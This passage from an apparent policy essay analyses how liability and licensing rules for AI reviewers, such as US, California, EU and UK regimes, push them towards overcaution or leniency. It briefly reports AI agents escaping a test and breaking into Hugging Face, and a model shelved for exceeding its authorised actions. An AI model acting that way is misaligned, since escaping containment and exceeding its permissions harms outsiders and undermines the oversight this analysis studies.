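The defence gives an IVO a reason to report every weakness it can think of. Suppose its licence is worth 40 units and the government would discover half of the failures the IVO missed. Leaving out a weakness that has a 1% chance of making a model unacceptable costs the IVO 0.2 units on average (1% × 50% × 40). If writing up the weakness and a fix costs 0.01 units, the IVO is better off reporting any weakness with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of making the model unacceptable.

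Suppose also that each failure would do 90 units of harm and each fix would cost the developer 1 unit. A fix is then worth making only if the weakness has more than a 1 in 90 chance of causing a failure. When the chance is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 90, the IVO protects itself by recommending a fix that costs more than it saves. The government would also have to find the serious warnings among the trivial ones, as it does in Takáts's model of bank reporting.

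When a model proves unacceptable, an IVO has a defence only if the fixes it recommended were adequate and the developer failed to make them. A long list of recommendations is therefore not enough by itself, and an IVO is safest if it asks for slightly more than its client will do. For example, if an IVO recommends the fifteen most important fixes and the developer makes them all, it has no defence when some other weakness makes the model unacceptable. If it had recommended twenty and the developer had skipped the one that turned out to matter, it would have kept its licence.

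The bill limits how long an IVO can hedge. Within 14 days of receiving a report, the developer must describe what it has done or will do in response. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. An IVO that approves a partial response would struggle to blame the developer later, so one that fears liability would call the response inadequate. The revocation rule also refers to models "verified by the IVO" without defining the phrase, so an IVO that never plainly approved anything might argue that it had verified nothing.

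A negative opinion would give the developer more work and some embarrassment, since the developer has to publish a summary of the report, but it would not block a release by itself. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use. Most false alarms under the bill would therefore do less harm than the refusals in the threshold model.

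Because developers choose their IVO, IVOs also have a reason not to be overcautious. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill focused on "only the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). With so few clients available, an IVO could lose much of its income if its long lists of trivial weaknesses drove one away. Revocation might also be rarer than the word "require" suggests. The Under Secretary still has to decide whether a model fell short, and may hesitate to revoke if only two or three IVOs exist and developers are legally obliged to use one.

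The bill only partly addresses the temptation to hide old mistakes, which Banerjee and colleagues suspected among Indian loan officers. An IVO that learns that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid has seven days to say so in a supplemental report. The report can count towards its defence, but the IVO must also show that the failure was not due to "any deficiency" in its own assessment. An IVO that admits a careless mistake could therefore still lose its licence.

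### Weighing benefits against risks

The main safeguard against excessive caution is the bill's definition of an acceptable level of risk mitigation. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is almost the same condition that sets the right threshold, which was 10% in the main example.

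The definition helps an IVO that took a sensible risk. Suppose that, in the main example, the IVO approves a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous and the disaster happens. The precautions were acceptable under the bill's test, so the disaster is not in itself a reason to revoke the licence. This protects the IVO only if the Under Secretary judges the approval by what was known at the time.

It also gives a developer grounds to object to needless demands. The corrective actions in an IVO's report are supposed to be those "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation, so no further fix is required if the benefits already outweigh the risk.

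But the test can be too lenient because it compares totals. Suppose that, for the model with a 5% chance of danger, a fix costing 0.1 units would cut the chance to 2.5%. The fix would reduce expected harm by 2.25 units (2.5% of 90), so the developer should make it. Yet on a literal reading of the test, the IVO could not call the fix necessary, because the model already passes. The Learned Hand formula handles this case better because it compares the cost of each extra precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

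The estimates of benefit may also be poor. IVOs would be licensed to assess dangers, and they would get much of their information about a model's benefits from the developer that hoped to sell it. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could make a great deal of risk look justified.

The bill does not list repeatedly condemning acceptable models as a ground for revoking an IVO's status. An IVO that overstates a danger might be breaching its duty to report accurately, but one that is merely too cautious faces little risk of revocation. The Under Secretary could add such a ground, because the list is a minimum and the bill allows further rules. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This power is not limited to favourable findings, and using it on alarming ones would be an inexpensive way to detect false alarms.

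### The bill's prospects

The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The office of his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

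The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expects the Democrat Frank Pallone to become the committee's chairman in January. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and someone would have to introduce it again.

Trahan was already rewriting the July text by 1 December and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues list no changes to IVOs' immunity or licences. The July text therefore shows what legislators have considered, but no AI reviewer has yet gained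 its protection or faced its penalties.

### California's auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

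The definition leaves out much of what AI evaluators do. For example, a group that tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon is not obviously checking compliance with state law. An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California State Assembly analysis, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final version does not.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards where these exist, keep their records for ten years, and sign a statement that they followed the law. An audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. An auditor who breaks these rules can be removed from the register and referred to the state's attorney general, but first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. For licensed accountants, the state accountancy board investigates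 instead.

AB 1405 sets no fine, gives injured people no new right to sue, and does not make auditors liable merely for missing a danger. An auditor who leaves out something they found would probably break the law's reporting rules, and a client might sue over a careless audit under ordinary law. Milad Pira, an assistant professor at the state university in Bakersfield, told the local television station KERO that auditors who fail to flag a serious problem are liable for the omission, but the enacted text has no such provision.

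The final law forbids the people doing an audit to seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it, but not afterwards. They can therefore start work for the client soon after signing a favourable report, which gives them a reason to be lenient. KERO also reported that a company could not hire its auditor for 12 months after an audit, but that rule was in an earlier draft.

Under SB 813, the agency has to write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these must consider failures to follow standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. A single wrong conclusion is not on the list, although a series of them might suggest incompetence. Unlike the revocation rule in the FRONTIER Act, the competence ground could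 apply equally to an IVO that repeatedly judged safe systems unsafe.

SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. An audit might also count against a company that commissioned it and ignored the results. Companies that expect to be sued therefore have a reason to want an audit, and a stronger reason to want a favourable one.

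An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have protected developers much more, by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise. That version failed, but the legislature rewrote the bill and passed it a month after Weil wrote, in a July article in AI Frontiers, that SB 813 had failed. Removing the presumption also matters for reviewers, because clients would value a certificate more if it nearly decided a lawsuit, and would put more pressure on the reviewer issuing it.

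On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to open the register and publish the rules for IVOs in 2027, well ahead of the deadlines in the two laws. He also told the agency to work with outside experts and recommend by 16 November 2026 whether IVOs should work inside the offices of leading AI developers and check the developers' safety frameworks. The recommendations were also to cover a government-verified "kill switch" for advanced models and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

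Working inside a laboratory would help reviewers find dangers, as METR's visit to Anthropic did. It would also expose them to more claims under the same negligence rule. Their best excuse for missing a fault is that they could not see it. That is reasonable for an evaluator who can only send a model questions, but it would be harder to argue for one who works in the building and has access to the test results.

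### Connecticut and the European Union

Connecticut passed an AI law in spring 2026 that sets up a multi-year pilot scheme. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs, and Weil reports that their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. As in California, the most direct legal benefit goes to the company under review. With few approved IVOs, each approval would be more valuable, so an IVO would lose more if the state withdrew it. The state would also find it harder to withdraw an approval.

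The European Union relies more on the ordinary liability of certifiers. The AI Act ensures that some money is available for claims by requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless a member state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. National courts decide who can sue and what counts as careless, and they may disagree, as they did over the PIP breast implants.

The AI Act offers developers some protection against false alarms. A notified body must avoid imposing unnecessary burdens, and if it withdraws or restricts a certificate, it must give reasons and respond in proportion to the problem. Developers must also be able to appeal against its decisions. These rules make an unjustified refusal more likely to come to light, but they do not require the notified body to compensate a developer for the delay. Developers are also far more likely to appeal against a refusal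 than an approval, so appeals could push a nervous notified body towards leniency.

### Penalties for criticism

Many people who test AI models have no contract with the developer and no power to approve anything. Their main legal risk comes from finding flaws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers' terms of service discourage honest safety research. The terms often forbid getting around a model's safeguards, which testers may need to do. Researchers who break the terms could lose their accounts or be sued, so some may avoid the work or keep their results private.

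Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Developers would promise not to sue over research done in good faith and reported responsibly. They would also let trusted outsiders, such as universities, vouch for researchers whose accounts should stay open, and give researchers who lost access a fair way to appeal. The promise not to sue is of little use alone, because a developer can still end an evaluator's work in minutes by closing the evaluator's account.

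A case about social media shows how such a lawsuit could work. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about hate speech on the site. X accused the group of breaking its terms of service while collecting data, not of libel, and blamed the reports for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. The group had to defend itself for eight months before a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech.

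Suppose a small evaluator finds a serious fault in a model. It estimates that publishing the finding carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend and a 10% chance of losing access worth $300,000 in future work. Publishing would then cost it $40,000 on average, even if it won every case. Keeping quiet would cost it almost nothing, because it never certified the model and few victims would know it had found the fault.

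Government has done little to remove this risk. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting researchers who test generative AI from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the main obstacles came from companies' control of their own services, not from that law. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published two years after the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, still lists the same risks.

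The immunity in the FRONTIER Act applies only to licensed IVOs and only to losses from a catastrophe, so it would not help reviewers who are sued for their criticism. On its own, the immunity makes reviewers more lenient, but a rule that also protected honest criticism would make them stricter. A legislator who wanted to reduce reviewers' fear without encouraging them to approve everything would start by limiting lawsuits over honest criticism.

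### Harm done by a test

Testing can also cause harm directly. If an outside evaluator had run the test that OpenAI's agents escaped from, Hugging Face might have sued the evaluator for failing to contain the agents.

Liability for accidents during testing affects which tests reviewers choose more than the verdicts they reach. Suppose a realistic test of a model's hacking ability has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of damage to another company. The expected cost to the reviewer is $50,000. If the test adds only $30,000 to the fee, the reviewer will leave it out, even if it would have exposed a fault that later does far more damage. This caution makes the reviewer more likely to clear an unsafe model.

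But the other company never agreed to take part in the test, and an evaluator that pays nothing for escapes has less reason to prevent them. If better containment costs $10,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%, saving $40,000 in expected damage, liability gives the evaluator a reason to buy it. The evaluator might then run the test after all, because the extra fee covers the $20,000 combined cost of containment and the remaining risk. The argument is strongest when the evaluator controls the test environment. If the developer built it, as it often will for work inside its own offices, the developer is better placed to prevent an escape and should bear more of the loss.

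Testers can also commit a crime by getting into someone else's computer without permission. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research that aims to avoid harm. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so it less clearly protects someone who tests whether a model gives biased or dangerous advice.

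As worded, the FRONTIER Act might make an IVO immune from damage claims if its careless test led to a billion-dollar catastrophe, but not if the same carelessness led to a $5 million break-in. Evaluators could then be held liable for the accidents they are most likely to cause, while the immunity would cover rare accidents that would bankrupt them anyway.

### Two security chiefs

In-house reviewers seldom face claims from outsiders, who usually sue the company. The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation also fall on developers, not their staff. The closest precedents for personal liability come from cybersecurity, where American authorities have pursued two executives whose job was to judge and manage risk.

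Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged a payment of $100,000 and had the hackers sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days before he learned of the new one. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and of concealing a crime. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

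The other case followed an attack on SolarWinds, a software company, that came to light in 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update the company sent to thousands of customers, including parts of the American government. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's defences. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website about its passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

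Sullivan was convicted of concealing the hack and was not charged with failing to stop it. Similarly, the surviving claim against Brown was about whether a public statement was true. The SEC came closer to punishing bad security itself when it argued that the company's weak defences broke a law on internal accounting controls, but the judge held that the law concerned financial accounting. By contrast, under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, regulators can penalise bank executives who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their firm from breaking regulatory rules.

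An AI reviewer who deletes a failed test before an investigation has done something like what Sullivan did, but one who estimates a 5% chance of danger, records the reasons and clears the model has not. Punishing concealment gives staff no reason to block safe models, and it should make mistaken clearances easier to correct. However, two cases are weak evidence, and neither concerned AI.

Even so, security staff may have drawn a less helpful lesson from the SolarWinds case. The SEC's evidence included internal messages and presentations in which Brown and his colleagues had criticised the company's security. Staff who read about that may put fewer doubts in writing. Brown also spent two years as a defendant before the SEC dropped the case, much as Indian loan officers could spend years under investigation before being cleared. Reviewers who hear only that a security chief was sued after a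 disaster may become defensive about honest mistakes that no court has punished.

### Penalties and likely biases

The table covers legal and professional sanctions. It also includes the main commercial pressure where that pressure could reverse the sanctions' effect. The first two rows depend on a bill that has not become law.

| Reviewer | Sanction | What it punishes | Likely direction of bias |
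|---|---|---|---|
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Loss of licence; lawsuits over catastrophes only for wilful misconduct | Missing a failure, or recommending inadequate fixes | Too many warnings, unless fear of losing a client is stronger |
| Compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act | Ordinary lawsuits | Careless auditing | Extra checks and narrow conclusions |
| IVO in California | Suspension or loss of designation | Broken standards, dishonesty, conflicts of interest, incompetence | Box-ticking; lenient if clients press for approval |
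| Registered auditor in California, from 2029 | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Broken rules on independence, reporting and records | Box-ticking; lenient if clients press for approval |
| EU notified body | Damages in some countries, partly insured | Careless certification | Cautious, though appeals against refusals push the other way |
| Independent researcher | Lawsuit or loss of access | Breaking terms of service, sometimes as a pretext for punishing criticism | Silence, which favours release |
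| Evaluator running hazardous tests | Damages or prosecution | Harm to outsiders, or unauthorised access | Better containment, but fewer realistic tests |
| In-house safety staff | Prosecution for concealment; dismissal | Hiding problems from the authorities; displeasing the employer | More disclosure to regulators; otherwise towards whatever the employer wants |

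## What is known about people who review AI

There is very little direct evidence on how AI reviewers respond to the threat of liability. The most relevant evidence comes from British finance, where named managers can be personally penalised for failures in their part of the business, including failures of AI. This evidence is mainly testimony and surveys, and nobody has measured how many useful systems these managers reject.

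### Named managers in British finance

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of their responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in those areas. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), regulators also consider "personal culpability", which depends on whether the manager acted deliberately and whether their conduct fell below a reasonable standard. The regime therefore combines personal liability with a negligence rule whose standard of care is vague.

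No senior post is dedicated to AI. A firm's chief operations officer is usually responsible for its technology and its chief risk officer for its risk controls, but a manager in charge of insurance claims could also be responsible for an AI tool that handles them. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that this manager could avoid responsibility by blaming the IT department.

In October 2025 David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority told MPs that "somebody is on the hook" when a firm deploys AI, and that not understanding a system was no defence. He thought firms were adopting AI cautiously because "the buck stops with an individual" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

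Geale came close to saying that personal liability makes AI reviewers more cautious, and he presented that caution as a good thing. But he was giving an impression, and he was defending the regime as a reason not to create new rules for AI. The caution cannot have come from past punishments over AI, because he knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management of AI was inadequate. The FCA had, however, acted against a short-term lender that did not understand its own algorithm.

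At the same hearing, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England said firms classed about 70% of their AI uses as low-impact. That could reflect managers' fear of blame, but firms also had a good reason to start with minor tasks. Mutton said only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the models they used. His colleague Jonathan Hall argued that a firm needs to understand a model almost fully if the model could do serious harm, but can accept much less understanding if the risk is small. A firm that followed his advice would start with low-impact uses even if nobody could be punished for errors.

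### What the Treasury Committee heard

Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* in January 2026. Industry had told the MPs that unclear regulation was having a "chilling effect on high-end AI adoption", according to The Stack, a technology news site. Innovate Finance, a trade association, said senior managers struggled to assess the risk of harm to consumers. Regulators expect managers to show that they understand and control risks, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its answers. Burges Salmon, a law firm, said overlaps and inconsistencies in the rules "may limit braver adoption".

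These witnesses know the industry well but have interests in the outcome. A trade association wants rules that its members find easy to follow, and law firms sell advice about liability. The academics who responded for the Techno-Regulatory AI Sandbox, a British and Indian research project, had less obvious commercial interests. The summary of barriers in their submission, TRAIS (2025), lists costs, security, privacy, bias and distrust, but not managers' personal liability. They said that fear could make executives resist AI, but they mainly meant fear of structural change in the industry.

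The committee itself was more worried about leniency. It criticised regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach that did too little to manage the risks of AI. The Bank of England rejected that description in its reply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee also found that many firms, particularly insurers and international banks, had already adopted AI. It wanted clearer rules partly to protect consumers, so its report is more than a complaint that liability holds firms back.

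*Tech, trust and teamwork*, by Rathi and Edwards, the heads of the FCA and the data protection regulator, reports on a survey of 118 firms by the FCA and the Bank of England. In the survey, 20% of firms (about 24) called FCA rules a constraint on adopting AI, and 33% said the same of data protection. The 20% figure covers all the FCA's rules, not just personal liability. After meeting industry leaders in May 2025, Rathi and Edwards concluded that regulation was "not the main blocker" and that uncertainty and unfamiliarity mattered more. Regulators naturally prefer this explanation, though the uncertainty they describe could include uncertainty about liability.

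Rathi and Edwards do identify one area where liability may discourage adoption. They say firms worry about who is responsible for AI tools built by other companies, and that this can make them reluctant to adopt the tools, especially under the Senior Managers Regime. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible even when an outside supplier provides the AI. The supplier may not let them see how its system works, so a manager who wants to avoid blame may refuse it. Some of these refusals are sensible, though, because a tool is riskier when nobody at the firm can examine it.

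### A tool that fails one customer in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a senior manager who approves an AI tool after it does well in a trial. Advisers have warned that the tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the manager's firm has taken precautions. The tool cuts customers' wait for a decision from a month to two days. For 95% of them, the decision is the same as it would have been without the tool, but for the other 5% the tool fails badly. Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but says this is open to dispute.

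Whether approval was a good decision depends on how much harm the failures do. Suppose the tool handles 10,000 applications and a faster decision is worth £10 to a customer. The 9,500 customers it serves well gain £95,000, and the 500 failures would cancel that gain if each cost a customer £190. At £100 per failure, the loss is £50,000 and the manager should approve the tool, but at £400 the loss is £200,000 and the manager should reject it.

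A manager who expected regulators to notice only the 500 failures might reject the tool even at £100 per failure. Geale said the FCA looks at customer complaints and ombudsman cases, which would draw attention to the failures. But customers also complain about waiting a month for a decision, so a needless rejection of the tool is easier to detect than a needless rejection of an advanced AI model.

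The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI could cause harm. The FCA promised in March to publish examples of good and poor practice, and published them on 19 October. They include 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

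National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises the advice on accountability, which is that senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks of AI in their areas, and seek expert help where they need it. The guidance creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Managers can use its examples to recognise careless practice, but they cannot tell from the phrase "reasonable steps" whether one failure in twenty is acceptable.

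More detailed guidance could encourage box-ticking. Linklaters (2026), another law firm, argued before the guidance appeared that firms would have to treat any new guidelines on AI as rules.

The FCA also found that some firms were too lax. Some of them had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance. Personal liability evidently did not make all these firms careful. But the FCA chose its examples to teach lessons, so they don't show how common such failures are, and other firms may still be overcautious.

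Liability has not prevented widespread adoption either. In a survey published in October 2026, 86% of 196 respondents said they used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the questions and the mix of respondents had changed. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made. These figures don't measure how many useful tools firms turned down.

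### People who check AI's answers

Many more people check the individual outputs of AI systems than decide whether to release the systems. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for a Harvard law journal, Htin argues that people who check outputs can become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. For example, a social worker may be blamed for ignoring the data if they override an AI system and a tragedy follows, or for accepting the system's advice if it was discriminatory.

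If the two kinds of blame are equally severe, they need not bias the social worker's decisions. But blame may depend on whether the reviewer agreed with the AI. Suppose a doctor is checking scans for tumours. Missing a tumour does 95 units of harm and an unnecessary biopsy does 5, so the doctor should order a biopsy if the chance of a tumour is above 5%. If the doctor bears 2% of the harm from either mistake, the threshold that is best for the doctor is also 5%.

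Now suppose a court would be much harsher on a doctor who dismissed an AI system's warning, so that the doctor bears 10% of the harm from missing a tumour the system flagged. The doctor's threshold for ordering a biopsy after a flagged scan falls to about 1%. If the court would be more forgiving when the system also missed the tumour, so that the doctor bears only 0.4% of the harm, the threshold for an unflagged scan rises to about 21%. A purely self-interested doctor would then be overcautious in ordering a biopsy for a flagged patient with a 3% chance of cancer, and too lenient in not ordering one for an unflagged patient with a 15% chance.

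Liability might also make people check AI outputs more carefully, but only if they can stay alert. Htin cites a 2016 study in which participants followed a robot towards a blocked exit during a simulated fire, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. This tendency to trust machines too much is called automation bias. People's attention also fades when they spend a long time watching a system that nearly always works.

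Htin's examples suggest that even very high stakes may not solve this problem. In 2021, the pilots of a Sriwijaya Air flight failed to notice for several minutes that an automatic engine control had malfunctioned, and the plane crashed. Their lives were at stake, which is more than they could have lost in court. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family. These cases show that liability sometimes fails to keep people alert. But because they are all accidents, they leave out the pilots and drivers who stayed alert because they feared the consequences, so we can't use them to estimate how often liability works.

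Htin recommends designing the work so that people have to think for themselves. For example, a judge could write down their reasoning before seeing an AI system's risk score, then explain any disagreement with it. An AI safety reviewer could use the raw test results to estimate the danger before reading the developer's conclusion. This might reduce the influence of the developer's opinion without making the reviewer more afraid of either error.

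Checking an AI system's outputs differs from approving the system for use in ways that matter for liability. A doctor may have minutes to check an AI tool's reading of a scan, and a mistake usually harms one patient. A reviewer may have weeks to decide whether a hospital should use the tool, and can choose what to test. If the tool reads 100,000 scans and causes serious harm in 0.1% of cases, one mistaken approval harms 100 patients. The doctor's main difficulty may be staying alert, while the reviewer has to judge incomplete evidence and perhaps resist pressure from the developer. A penalty that makes doctors more attentive might therefore do little to improve a reviewer's decisions.

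### Two company decisions in 2026

AI companies' release decisions have much larger stakes, but it is hard to tell what motivated them. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Fear of personal liability is unlikely to have been the main reason for OpenAI's caution. The United States has no equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime for AI developers, and the two security chiefs US authorities pursued were accused mainly of concealing problems or misleading people. OpenAI had more obvious reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have led to lawsuits against the company and further damaged its reputation. Staff may still have feared losing their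 jobs if they cleared the model and it did harm.

OpenAI also bore much of the loss from the delay, unlike an Indian loan officer who refused a good borrower, so it had a strong commercial reason to release the model if it believed the risk was acceptable. But outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was overcautious without an estimate of how dangerous the tests suggested the model was.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Competition is the most obvious explanation. Legal risk could also have contributed, since a company may be easier to sue if it breaks a firm promise, but that is speculation.

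The change may have weakened the position of Anthropic's own reviewers. A reviewer who found the safeguards inadequate could previously say that the company had promised to pause, but the new policy lets executives answer that a competitor is too close behind. This pressure favours leniency even if nobody threatens the reviewer.

The two companies made these decisions about seven months apart under much the same American law, so a difference in personal liability is a poor explanation for why one became stricter and the other more lenient. Their decisions also do not show what either company would have done if a named person had been liable for the result.

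### The missing study

No published study seems to have asked AI reviewers to judge the same safety files under different liability rules. Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could build 20 AI systems, hide serious faults in six of them, and write a file of test results for each. Because they would know which systems were dangerous, they could count false clearances and false alarms.

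They could recruit 300 professional evaluators and randomly assign 60 to each of five payment schemes:

| Group | Payment |
|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed fee |
| 2 | A fee, minus a penalty for every dangerous system cleared |
| 3 | A fee, minus a penalty for clearing a dangerous system carelessly, under a published standard |
| 4 | The same as group 3, but with only an instruction to take "reasonable care" |
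| 5 | A fee, minus penalties for both errors in proportion to the harm they do |

If personal liability makes reviewers overcautious, group 2 should block more safe systems than group 1 without catching enough extra dangerous ones to justify the loss. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would test the effect of a vague standard. Group 5 would show whether also penalising false alarms removes the bias. To imitate pressure from a client, half of the evaluators in each group could also lose a bonus whenever they blocked a system. If liability corrects leniency, it should improve these evaluators' decisions the most.

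The researchers should also ask each evaluator to estimate the chance that a system is dangerous before deciding whether to clear it. If evaluators in groups 1 and 2 both put the danger at 8% but only group 1 clears the system, the penalty has changed the level of danger evaluators will accept. If group 2 instead puts the danger at 15%, the penalty has changed how they read the evidence, much as the payment schemes changed how loan officers in the Indian experiment rated the same loans. Letting evaluators buy extra tests would show whether liability leads them to investigate more or just to refuse more often.

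An experiment could not reproduce the fear of losing a career, and evaluators would know that no real disaster could follow. They might also search harder for faults if they suspected the researchers had hidden some. The experiment would therefore be better at comparing rules than at predicting how often reviewers would block real systems.

Changes in the law could help fill that gap. In July 2026 the House of Lords was considering a bill to remove the more prescriptive parts of the Senior Managers Regime, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). If it passes, researchers could compare which AI tools managers approve before and after the change. But the bill may reduce paperwork more than personal liability, and AI tools will keep changing. A cleaner comparison would follow one tool through an international bank's approval process in London and New York, where the managers' personal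 liability would differ. Even then, researchers would need the bank's records of the tools it rejected, which firms have little reason to publish.
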